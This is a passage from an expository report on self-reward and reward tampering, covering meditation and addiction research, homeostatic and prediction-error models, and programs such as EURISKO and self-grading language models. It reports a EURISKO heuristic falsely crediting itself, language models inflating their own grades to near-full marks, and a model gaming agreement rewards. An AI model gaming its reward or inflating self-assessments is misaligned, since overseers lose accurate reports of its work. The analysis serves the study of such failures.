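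The scanner recorded him at rest, in a preparatory meditation, and in the second to fifth jhanas (he moved his head too much in the first). Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose steeply in the second jhana, fell nearly to its resting level in the third, and was below it by the fifth. The brain areas for movement, vision and hearing became less active. Hagerty and colleagues therefore rejected the explanations that he was making small rhythmic movements, which can bring on ecstatic states, or recalling the sights and sounds of a happy time.

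They suggest instead that he may have given himself a rapid series of tiny tasks, such as noticing the exact moment when a breath ends, so that he was constantly succeeding at something. This would be close to what Minsky feared, since the meditator would have the pleasure of success while accomplishing almost nothing. It would also be hard for Ainslie to explain, because these successes would come too quickly for much appetite to build. However, activity dropped after the second jhana, which might mean that the reward does run out. Hagerty and colleagues mention short-term tolerance as a possible cause of the drop.

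The increase in the second jhana was moderate, although the man described his joy as extreme. Hagerty and colleagues think a modest reward signal may feel intense when the rest of the brain is quiet. If so, the meditator changes both the signal and how strongly he experiences it, partly by shutting out the world. Like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, he would have to give up information about his surroundings to do so.

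Results from one man can show only that self-reward by thought alone may be possible. He was in each state only once in the scanner, in a fixed order, so a slow drift in the machine's readings could explain some of the differences. The scanner also cannot distinguish dopamine from the brain's own opioids, which act in the same small region.

Larger studies have looked at different questions. Ferguson, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward, salience, and attentional networks are activated by religious experience*, scanned 19 devout Mormons and found in four separate tasks that the nucleus accumbens became active one to three seconds before their spiritual feelings peaked. But believers generally understand such feelings as coming from God, so this may be closer to Ainslie's idea of a reward that people attach to something outside themselves. *Rajyoga meditation induces grey matter volume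 changes* (2020) compared 40 meditators with 40 other people and found that the meditators were happier and had more grey matter in regions that process reward. It measured the size of these regions, not their activity, and happier people may be more likely to take up meditation.

Hagerty and colleagues report that people who practise the jhanas need less effort to reach them over time, and that nobody has described withdrawal symptoms after stopping. The traditional sequence leads from the intense pleasure of the first jhana to contentment in the third and calm in the fourth, and the man in the study spent only about two minutes in each. If self-produced joy worked like an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, we would expect some practitioners to stay in the most pleasurable state for as long as they could instead of moving on.

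## Why do organisms resist self-stimulation only in part?

Half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept eating when they could stimulate themselves instead, and most rats gave up cocaine for sweet water. A good explanation has to cover both the rats that resisted and those that did not. Researchers have proposed explanations based on natural selection, bodily need, the body's reactions against drugs, and the number of separate systems that motivate an animal, and more than one could be right.

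### Selection and new routes to reward

An animal that could easily raise its own reward signal would have less reason to feed and mate, so it should leave fewer descendants. Suppose two versions of the example creature have offspring in proportion to the meals they eat. The first cannot stimulate itself and eats at every step, while the second can do so just by deciding to and eats only at every fifth step. The second leaves a fifth as many offspring, so after three generations its lineage is 1/125 the size of the first's.

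Singh, Lewis and Barto's work on evolved reward functions suggests a formal version of this argument. In the computer experiments described earlier, they scored each reward function $r$ by the average fitness $F$ of the simulated animals that learned from it. If the search could also vary the body $b$, including which internal parts the learner's decisions can reach, it would look for

$$(r^*, b^*) = \arg\max_{r,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\bigl[F(h)\bigr],$$

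where $h$ is an animal's life history and $P$ describes the environments $e$ that its ancestors lived in. This search needs no concept of tampering, because it discards any body in which tampering lowers fitness. But a route to reward that existed in none of those environments makes no difference to the average, so selection cannot have closed it. Selection should also leave some harmless routes open, since a learner that could not influence its own hormones or call up memories would be worse at other things.

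Nesse and Berridge (1997) argue in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them are evolutionarily new. They bypass the systems that process information about the world and act directly on old brain mechanisms, falsely signalling a benefit to the organism's fitness. In *Why Drugs Please Humans* (1998), an article on the Media Awareness Project's site, Nesse accepts that sex and chocolate also affect dopamine, but says that natural stimulation has built-in dampening mechanisms, which substances that act directly on the brain avoid.

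Whether a drug is too new for defences to have evolved depends on how much it harms reproduction. Suppose a heritable weakness for injected drugs reduces the number of descendants by 1% per generation. The odds of having it would then halve in about 69 generations, or 1,700 years for humans. Doctors began using hypodermic syringes in the 1850s, about seven generations ago, so the odds would have fallen by 7% since then. A 10% reduction per generation would already have halved them, but few people in any generation have injected drugs, so the average reduction has probably been much smaller.

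Sullivan and Hagen (2002), in *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, object that humans and mind-altering plants have evolved together for millions of years, and cite as evidence the adaptations that let mammals break down the drugs in these plants. *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) puts more weight on technology, and argues that fermentation, distillation and purification have developed faster than the human genome could evolve defences against toxins. These views are compatible if the old defences work against the small doses in a leaf but fail against a concentrated extract.

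The evolutionary account is hard to test because it can fit almost any result. For example, tobacco had the highest rate of dependence in the American survey, and one can describe it either as an old plant or as a drug that people now take in a new way. The account also does not explain why half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept eating. Their wild ancestors never encountered electrodes, so selection cannot have prepared the rats to resist them, and whatever kept them eating must have evolved for another purpose.

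### When hunger outweighs stimulation

Hunger may have protected those rats by making food more rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a general formula for rewards that depend on need. Like the homeostatic models described earlier, theirs rewards movement towards a set point. It combines $N$ bodily quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, into one drive:

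$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\bigr|^{\,n}}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t).$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the current level of quantity $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $K_t$ is the change a meal or drink makes to the body's state $H_t$. The constants $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive grows. The formula fits several facts about animal behaviour if $n > m > 1$.

Suppose the creature has an energy store of 6 and a set point of 10, as in the earlier example. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is again 16, and a meal that adds 2 units again gives a reward of 12. A second such meal gives 4. A third overshoots the set point and gives −4. If the creature is also 4 units short of water, the first meal gives only about 6.1, because the thirst remains. Similarly, in animals, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

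Keramati and Gutkin prove that an organism that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it discounts the future. In discrete time, the proof takes one line. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$,

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t.$$

The left side is the organism's return. The right side is its starting drive minus a penalty for every later deviation, so the highest return comes from the smallest deviations.

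The equation also limits the return from tampering. Because the drive is never negative, no plan can return more than $D_0$, which is 16 for this creature. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating two meals and then staying at the set point returns $12 + 0.9 \times 4 = 15.6$. A permanent false reading of 10 would return 16, so the creature would gain 0.4 by tampering instead of eating, even though it would starve. The incentive is much weaker than in the earlier example, where constant stimulation returned 10 and eating returned 6. A temporary false reading is worse than food, because the creature loses the reward when the drive returns. If the reading is false at every second step, the return is only about 8.4.

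This protection fails if an electrode drives the reward signal directly, but a hungry enough creature may still choose food. In the example, a meal at a gap of $g$ from the set point gives a reward of $g^2 - (g-2)^2 = 4g - 4$. Suppose a burst of stimulation always gives a reward of 10, and the creature takes whichever reward is larger at the moment. It will stimulate itself until the gap exceeds 3.5, and then eat. The gap is largest at 10, when the store is empty and a meal gives a reward of 36. If each burst gives more than 36, the creature will starve even when food is available.

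The rats' behaviour fits this prediction, since those that gave up food had also pressed faster for stimulation beforehand. Mice pressing for light did not slow down as they would have for food, which also makes sense because the light did not reduce a need. Results from some of Olds's electrodes are harder to explain this way, since hunger or testosterone changed how rewarding the current was. At those sites the current may have acted before the brain finished combining the stimulus with the body's needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* also supports the link between need and reward, by applying the theory to dopamine responses to salt.

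The critic can also wrongly estimate what a meal will do for the body. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals pecked at a key to get water by mouth. The experimenters then disconnected this key and gave the animals another. If the new key delivered water by mouth, the animals soon switched to it, but if it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, they ignored it. When water came by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped. The critic therefore seems to estimate the benefit of a drink from its taste and feel, while the need falls only when the water reaches the body. On this view, saccharin is rewarding because the estimate is too high.

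To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$, independent of need, for very tasty food. With a bonus of 5, the third meal in the example gives a reward of $-4 + 5 = 1$, so the creature eats it and ends up above its set point. A fourth meal would give a reward of $-7$, so the creature stops. Need still limits how much the creature eats, but the limit is higher.

In another simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from their set point without knowing which actions would help. Over 1,500 trials, none strayed more than 61 units from it. Each step away brought a small punishment, so the agents could learn to avoid extreme states without visiting them. A starving animal could learn to turn back in the same way, as long as its critic still receives accurate information about its body.

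Keramati, Gutkin and colleagues later applied the theory to cocaine in *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (2017). In this model, cocaine quickly moves an internal quantity towards its set point, which is rewarding, while long use slowly shifts the set point. The same arithmetic shows why use would escalate. If the creature's level is 6 and its set point is 10, a dose that raises the level by 2 gives a reward of 12, and two doses reach the set point. If the set point has risen to 14, the same dose gives a reward of 28 and the creature needs four doses, so the critic that normally limits consumption now rewards more of it.

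### Reactions that oppose a drug

The body also counteracts drugs more directly. Alcohol lowers an animal's temperature, and Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which a signal preceded each daily injection. The drop in temperature was large on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. In the homeostatic model, this warming is an ordinary learned action, which earns reward because it reduces the deviation the alcohol would cause.

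Richard Solomon and John Corbit had proposed a broader principle in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974). In their theory, any strong feeling triggers an opposite process. If the first effect has strength $a$ and the opposing one has strength $b$, the organism feels the difference, $a - b$. The opposing process starts slowly, outlasts its cause and grows stronger with repetition, so a drug that at first gives intense pleasure and a mild after-effect will later give little pleasure and a severe after-effect.

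The body's opposing process should discourage tampering, because it shrinks the reward each time, but it can also make stopping harder. Suppose a creature's normal state is worth 0 and a dose adds 1 for a single step. After long use, the opposing process subtracts 1.2 at every step until the creature has gone three steps without the drug. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the drug forever returns $-0.2/(1-0.9) = -2$, while stopping returns $-1.2 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) \approx -3.25$. The creature would have been better off never starting, but it now does better by continuing. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing returns −20 and stopping about −3.6, so a more patient creature would quit.

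Opponent processes explain tolerance and withdrawal well, but they do not seem to limit direct stimulation much. Valenstein and Beer's rat showed no sign of stopping over 20 days of constant access, whereas a strong opponent process should have changed its pressing noticeably. These processes may act mainly on a drug's effects elsewhere in the body, or on parts of the brain that the electrode bypassed.

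Repeated drug use can make the reward system more responsive. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews evidence that cocaine strengthens the connections that excite dopamine neurons. The change lasted at least three months in animals that had given themselves cocaine, compared with a week in animals that had worked for food. So a drug user's body may weaken some of the drug's effects while strengthening the learning that leads to its use.

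### Wanting and liking

A brain has many sources of motivation, and an electrode usually reaches only some of them. If hunger, thirst and fear can still influence behaviour, they may interrupt self-stimulation even when it is very rewarding. On this account, stimulation should crowd out other activities most easily where many reward-related fibres run together. The results from Rossi and Stutz's rats, which had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, fit this prediction, though stimulation there may simply have been more rewarding.

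The neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides reward into partly separate systems. "Liking" is the pleasure of something like a sweet taste, and "wanting" is the pull that makes an animal go and get it. In a 1998 review, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported that rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in their striatum no longer sought food or ate on their own. But when sugar was put in their mouths, they still made the facial movements of rats enjoying a taste. Pleasure seems to depend more on the brain's opioids. In people, drugs that block opioids make tasty food seem less pleasant.

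If different systems produce pleasure and motivation, someone can crave a drug without enjoying it. Nesse and Berridge argue that this is why people can go on using drugs that no longer bring them pleasure. The distinction also helps explain why Heath's patient kept pressing a button that made him irritable, and why the woman with the stimulator begged others to limit her access to it. Separate systems can therefore support resistance, but they can also weaken it, because losing enjoyment of a drug does not directly reduce wanting.

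In reinforcement learning terms, wanting belongs largely to the learner. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, notes that it corresponds closely to the value that the value predictor assigns to a state the organism could reach. Learning normally corrects this value to keep it in line with the rewards the critic gives. Redish's model describes how a drug could prevent that correction.

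### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

In ordinary learning, an organism that moves from state $S_k$ to state $S_l$ compares what it finds with what it predicted:

$$\delta = \gamma^d\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k), \qquad V(S_k) \leftarrow V(S_k) + \eta\,\delta.$$

$R$ is the reward, $V$ is the predicted value, $d$ is the time spent in $S_k$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Once the prediction is right, $\delta$ is zero and the value stops changing. Redish assumes that dopamine carries $\delta$, and that a drug such as cocaine adds a surge $D$ of its own:

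$$\delta = \max\bigl\{\gamma^d\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k) + D(S_l),\; D(S_l)\bigr\}.$$

Without the maximum, $D$ would act like a small extra reward. If $R$ is 1, $D$ is 0.025, and we ignore discounting and any later reward, the value would rise to 1.025 and stay there. The maximum keeps $\delta$ from falling below $D$, so every dose produces a positive error, however high the prediction already is, and the value keeps rising. With a learning rate of 0.1, each dose eventually adds 0.0025, so 400 more doses raise the value by 1. A drug that began as rewarding as a meal could then compete with a meal twice as rewarding.

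Redish's model therefore explains how addiction can develop gradually. In his simulations, experienced agents were more likely to choose the drug over a given alternative, although they still chose the alternative if it was large enough. Raising the cost also reduced drug use, but it reduced choices of natural rewards almost twice as fast. He suggests that this is why paying people to avoid drugs works only partly, and predicts that it will work best early on. He contrasts his model with theories of rational addiction, in which users judge that continuing is worth it, whereas his agents end up choosing a smaller reward over larger ones.

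Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that real values grow without limit. In one variation, he made each dose reduce the effect of all rewards and drugs by 1%. Values then stayed finite, but the agents behaved much as before. After 100 doses, an ordinary reward has 37% of its original effect, so this kind of tolerance also weakens rewards that might compete with the drug.

### Testing the model

Dopamine recordings support part of the model. Keiflin and Janak report that food causes less and less dopamine release as an animal learns to expect it, while cocaine continues to cause release after long training. *Experience-dependent effects of cocaine self-administration/conditioning* found that, after 12 training sessions, cocaine released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens when animals received it with a cue for cocaine than with a cue for no reward. This result fits poorly with a constant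 $D$, but expectation did not cancel the response as it does with food.

A stricter test uses blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward. In Redish's model, cocaine always produces a positive prediction error, so the animal should learn about the new cue too. In a 2007 experiment with rats, Panlilio and colleagues found that blocking did occur with cocaine, contrary to the model's prediction.

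In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued that cocaine was a poor choice for this test. Cocaine raises dopamine mainly by slowing its removal, and can reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts of firing thought to carry prediction errors. But Keiflin and Janak cite a study in which cocaine increased burst firing in awake rats, so this defence of the model is uncertain.

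Jaffe and colleagues repeated the test with 134 rats that received either food or nicotine. For ten daily sessions, half of each group got the reward with a first cue, such as a light, while the others got the reward and the cue at separate times. All the rats then had four sessions in which a second cue, such as a tone, came with the reward. Finally, the rats could press one lever that produced the second cue and another that did nothing. The table shows the average share of presses on the lever that produced the cue, so 0.50 means no preference.

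| Reward | First cue already predicted the reward | First cue did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine, as Redish would expect. However, neither nicotine group clearly preferred the lever for the second cue, so both may have learned too little about that cue for blocking to show. The direct comparison of food and nicotine also fell short of statistical significance. The best support for Redish came from the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. They pressed for the second cue 74% of the time, but Jaffe and colleagues selected them by their performance, and seven is a very small group.

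Stronger evidence comes from experiments that used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons. Steinberg and colleagues (2013), whose work Keiflin and Janak describe, used a design much like Millard and colleagues' experiment with added sounds. Rats learned about a new cue if they received the stimulation while eating sugar they already expected, but not if they received it between trials. In a further experiment, stimulation when expected sugar failed to arrive slowed the rats' loss of interest.

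An artificial prediction error can therefore drive learning as Redish proposed, but its timing matters. Cocaine causes a delayed, long-lasting increase in dopamine pulses that does not clearly coincide with particular events. Much of this increase may resemble the stimulation between trials, which taught the rats nothing about the cue. This could explain why light prevents blocking while cocaine does not.

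*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) repairs Redish's model differently, by adding a reward threshold that rises during long use of the drug. The rising threshold can offset the drug's contribution to the prediction error, so the model predicts blocking for cocaine. The model also reproduces drug-seeking despite punishment and makes the simulated user more impulsive about ordinary rewards.

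Choice experiments raise another difficulty for the model. If every dose makes a drug more valuable, rats with the longest history of use should increasingly prefer it. Yet fewer than 15% of the most experienced rats kept choosing cocaine over sweet water. Saying that the others had not yet taken enough would make the prediction hard to refute. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* criticises such models more generally for neglecting social and psychological influences and for struggling to predict relapse or recovery. A model that leaves out social influences cannot predict, for example, the choices of the rats that consistently gave up drugs for company.

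### What would carry over to a built organism

These explanations involve different parts of the organism, and this affects whether a robot or program would share them.

| Explanation | Part involved | In a built organism |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Access to the critic | Only if its makers test many versions and discard those that tamper |
| Reward that depends on need | The critic's rule | Works if the critic has accurate information about the body |
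| Opposing reactions | The body's state and the critic's set points | Absent unless someone designs them |
| Separate motivational systems | Several critics, and the learner's "wanting" | Possible, but a single reward signal would leave them out |
| Redish's drug term | The learner | Possible if something can add to the prediction error |

Reward that depends on need is the easiest of these protections to copy in artificial agents. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* already does this, and treats the processes inside the agent's body as part of its environment. A robot could get less reward from each unit of charge as its battery filled, and like the creature, it would gain little from a false reading. But it would still have an incentive to raise the reward signal directly if it could.

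A learning program would probably not develop Redish's runaway values by accident. In the usual update rule, a constant addition to the error only shifts the final value by a fixed amount, as in the example where it settled at 1.025. The value grows without limit only if something also prevents the error from falling below the added amount. Brains may come closer to this condition than most programs, because dopamine neurons can increase their firing much more than they can reduce it.

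## What happens in programs that compute their own reward, and can the critic be protected?

Some programs contain their own critic, and programmers can read the code to see exactly how a score went wrong. An early case comes from EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University to discover new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games.

### A rule that took credit

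*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that the program stored each thing it knew as an entry with a list of properties. One of these was Worth, a score of up to 1,000 that the program adjusted with experience. In a game about designing fleets of spaceships, energy guns began with a Worth of 500. This fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to the guns. The program's fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

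EURISKO's rules of thumb, or heuristics, were also entries with Worth scores, and other things being equal, the program tended to run those with higher scores. Heuristics could write new heuristics. One of the first they produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see why at first, but then found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

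According to George Johnson, every entry originally listed Lenat as its creator, but as the program ran, more and more entries listed a heuristic. It was therefore normal to see a heuristic credited, which may have made H59's false credits harder to spot.

This was input tampering, because the program's rule for giving credit stayed the same but H59 gave it false information about which heuristic deserved credit. Adding a name to the program's conjectures didn't improve them, so the change benefited one heuristic but not the program as a whole. An organism with several learners could have the same problem if one raised its own score to the detriment of the others. H59 didn't need a concept of reward, because the scoring system promoted it once it existed, much as reward strengthens a habit in Turner's account.

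The problem was hard to fix because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards that Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Full access had also let the program change the code that controlled its own operation, which introduced a bug every time. One new heuristic was to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. Luckily, it was among the first that the program deleted.

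### An inherited critic that never changes

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, put the critic out of the learner's reach from the start. They wanted to know whether simulated creatures could learn when natural selection was the only outside feedback. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network chose its movements and learned during its life. The evaluation network judged how good its situation was, and its weights, which the creature inherited, never changed during its life. If $E(x_t)$ is the evaluation of what the creature observes at step $t$, its reward is

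$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1}),$$

so the creature learns to repeat movements that lead to situations its evaluation network rates more highly. In this report's terms the evaluation network is the critic.

Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone, but they published no code, few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each of the five original conditions 4,000 times. Their creatures lived on a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. They also tested creatures that used short lists of learned rules instead of neural networks. The table shows how many steps the average population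 lasted, with a limit of 2,000.

| Condition | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | Not tested |
| Random movement | 864 | Not tested |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Combining learning and evolution again worked best for both kinds of creature, but learning accounted for most of the advantage. Among the creatures with neural networks, adding learning to evolution gained about 239 steps, while adding evolution to learning gained only about 61. Evolution without learning did slightly worse than moving at random. Half of the populations with both died out within 888 steps, which may have been too little time for selection to produce a good critic.

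These creatures could not tamper with their critics because their only actions were moves in four directions. The reward formula would also have limited what they could gain from tampering. Over a lifetime, the rewards add up to the last evaluation minus the first. If evaluations lie between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 1, and a creature that fixed its evaluation at the maximum would get no further reward. Need-dependent reward limits the gain from a false reading in a similar way.

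### Language models that grade their own work

A language model that grades its own work has a much shorter route to reward than H59 had. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two models that are small by current standards. They had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The experiment had three conditions:

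| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score, whatever grade the model gives |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade, from 0 to 1 |

The outside score for reviews and sums depended on whether the answer was right. For summaries, it was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from letting the grade set the reward.

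Training ran for 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of a task. In each round the model answered and, in two of the conditions, graded its answer. Training made both the answer and the grade more likely if the reward was above a running average of recent rewards, and less likely if it was below.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward quickly rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The paper measures grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade did not set the reward, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative, which means the models sometimes graded themselves too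 harshly.

The paper suggests that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks, where a high grade is a safer source of reward than a good answer. There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. A model that always gives itself full marks has an inflation of exactly

$$1 - \text{accuracy},$$

so it will show little inflation on an easy task and a lot on a hard one. An inflation of 0.20 on film reviews is what we would see if a model gave itself full marks every time and got 80% of the reviews right. The model could be just as willing to inflate its grades on both tasks.

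The 0.55 for summaries in the Honest condition is also hard to interpret. A good summary can use different words from the reference and get a low ROUGE score, so a model that rates its summary at 0.75 might be judging quality fairly. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence because both use the same scoring method, though some of it may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades. The paper doesn't report repeated runs or margins of error, so small differences could be due to chance.

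Accuracy suffered because the reward no longer depended on the quality of the answer. Training still changed the model's answers, but only according to the grades that happened to follow them. Once the grades were stuck near the maximum, the running average would have caught up with them, and training would have had almost no effect on either the grades or the answers. Suppose the average is 0.6 when the grade jumps to 1 and stays there. If each round closes a tenth of the gap between them, the remaining gap after 22 rounds is $0.4 \times 0.9^{22} \approx 0.04$.

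Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades, so grade inflation did not always replace the task. The paper suggests that more capable models may treat good answers and high grades as two sources of reward. But the reward in this condition did not directly depend on whether the sums were correct, so Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had.

### Rewarding agreement instead of grades

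A model can also supply its own reward without giving a grade. It can answer a question several times and treat the most common answer as correct, or it can get more reward for answers that it gives with more confidence. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question twice and gets a reward of 1 if its answers agree. If it gives the right answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \frac{dA}{dp} = 2(2p-1).$$

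The slope is positive when $p$ is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Training therefore makes the model more accurate on questions it already gets right more than half the time, and less accurate on the rest. If it learns each question separately, it ends up always giving whichever answer it favoured at the start.

Whether overall accuracy rises depends on the mix of questions. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on 70% of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, its accuracy starts at 51% and rises to 70%. If it has a 90% chance on 40% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, its accuracy starts at 60% and falls to 40%, because it becomes certain of its mistakes. The reward rises to 1 in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the reward alone whether accuracy rose or fell.

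A real model doesn't learn each question separately, so a worse collapse is possible. It could game the reward, without tampering with it, by answering "yes" to everything. Its answers would always agree and it would get the full reward, but it would be right only when the correct answer was "yes". On questions with many possible answers, repeating one answer would bring accuracy close to zero.

### How closely do these programs resemble an organism?

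Ackley and Littman's creatures are the closest to an animal. They inherit a critic that responds to their surroundings and their bodies, and they learn from its output but cannot change the critic itself. Their decisions cannot release a hormone or call up a memory, as an animal's can, so they can influence what the critic receives only by moving around.

EURISKO is more like an organism in which the learner has access to everything, including the critic's records and the barriers around them. No known animal has that much access to its own brain. A drug or an electrode gives a person more access than evolution did, but the person still cannot rewrite the brain's circuits at will.

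The self-grading model is less like an animal than it first appears, because it sets its reward directly. People who tried to raise activity in their own midbrains had much weaker control, and needed practice and often feedback to achieve it. The model also has no body to maintain, so it will not starve if it only gives itself full marks. Its grade becomes a reward only because a separate training program copies it into the update, and the people running the training can stop the copying.

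A program that rewards agreement among its own answers is more like an animal, because the rule that compares the answers is fixed and the model can influence only the rule's inputs.

### Isolating the critic or fixing it for life

The protected code in EURISKO is a simple form of isolation. Protecting only the rule that calculated Worth would not have stopped H59, which falsified the list of discoverers without changing the rule. The protection also had to cover the records that the rule used, or check them. Likewise, a critic in a body can still respond to a sweetener or a false signal of fullness even if the agent cannot change the critic's rule. Isolating the critic from the rest of the body would leave it unable to detect hunger.

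Preventing the learner from writing to the critic is not enough either if the critic still reads the learner. For instance, a playroom agent that could erase its own predictions could still raise its reward for surprise.

Isolation also prevents the critic from using what the learner finds out. Someone who learns that a sweetener contains no energy cannot directly stop their critic from rewarding it. They can decide not to use it, and in time their body may adjust, but until then the reward signal will keep favouring the sweetener. EURISKO probably lost little from this isolation, because its attempts to improve its own control code had only produced bugs. A learner would lose more if its model of its situation were better than its critic's.

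Keeping the critic fixed for life prevents lasting changes to its rule, but also prevents the agent from correcting an inherited mistake. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's simulation, a creature in a tree is invisible to carnivores but cannot move to find food until it climbs down. If the evaluation network that serves as its critic rated trees too highly, learning would make the creature better at finding trees and staying in them, and only its descendants could have a better critic.

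The choice between a fixed critic and a revisable one depends on whether inherited mistakes are more common than tampering. Suppose that an inherited mistake is always fatal with a fixed critic, and that a revisable critic always corrects the mistake but allows one creature in ten to tamper fatally with its reward. If one creature in five is born into a world where the inherited critic is wrong, 20% of creatures with fixed critics die, compared with 10% of those with revisable ones. If the critic is wrong for only one creature in fifty, fixed critics are safer, because only 2% die. A fixed critic therefore suits a stable world, or a reward for something whose value rarely changes.

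### Keeping self-assessment out of the reward

In the Honest condition, a model assessed its own work without being rewarded for a high assessment. Grade inflation was lower on summaries and almost absent on the other tasks. But the reward had to be based on right answers or a reference summary that the experimenters supplied. This protects the critic by moving it back outside the agent. A fox has nobody to supply an outside score, and a program working on an unsolved problem may not either.

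Ignoring the grade also gives the model no reason to make it accurate. Designers who have the right answers could reward accurate grades directly by subtracting the squared error $(g-a)^2$ from the reward, where $g$ is the model's grade and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, its best grade is $g = p$, which gives an average penalty of $p(1-p)$.

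This penalty must not be the whole reward. A model could avoid it completely by giving a deliberately wrong answer and grading it 0. If the model also gets 1 for a right answer, its expected reward with an honest grade is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$, so it benefits from answering well as well as grading honestly. The method still needs right answers during training, although the grades could be useful later on questions without them.

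*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* warns that separating a model's grades from its reward may not be enough for models that understand their situation. If people use the grades to decide whether to release a model, or to choose data for its next round of training, the model could have a reason to inflate them even though they don't affect its immediate reward. The experiment didn't test this kind of inflation, which would require a model that cares about what happens after the current answer. The inflation in the experiment only required training that made high grades more likely.

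### Using several critics

An organism that relies on several critics is harder to deceive if they fail independently. Suppose each of three critics mistakes a fake meal for a real one 10% of the time, and also fails to recognise a real meal 10% of the time. The organism could pay a reward only if all three agree, or if at least two do:

| Rule for paying a reward | Fake meals rewarded | Real meals not rewarded |
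|---|---|---|
| One critic decides | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring all three critics to agree makes deception very rare, but it leaves more than a quarter of real meals unrewarded. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, though it requires building and running two more critics.

These figures depend on the critics failing independently. Three critics that rely on the same taste receptors will all respond to the same sweetener, so the failure rate returns to 10%. One drug can affect several critics through the blood, and an electrode placed where many reward-related fibres run together may bypass all of them. In EURISKO, every critic would have been exposed, however many there were, because the heuristics had access to all the code. Three copies of the same language model would probably share many mistakes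 too.

Using several critics can also make correction harder. If the world changes and an engineer updates only one of three critics, the two outdated ones will outvote it.

### Letting only an outer process revise the critic

Someone outside the system may still be able to correct a critic that the learner cannot change, if they have separate access and a reason to look. Lenat could edit the code that was protected from EURISKO, and he had found the problem by looking closely at a heuristic with a suspiciously good score.

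In animals, the outer process is natural selection, which can take many generations to spread a correction that an engineer could make to a robot in an afternoon. Suppose one animal in a thousand inherits a correction that gives it 10% more descendants per generation. The odds that an animal has it grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the correction takes about 72 generations to reach half the population.

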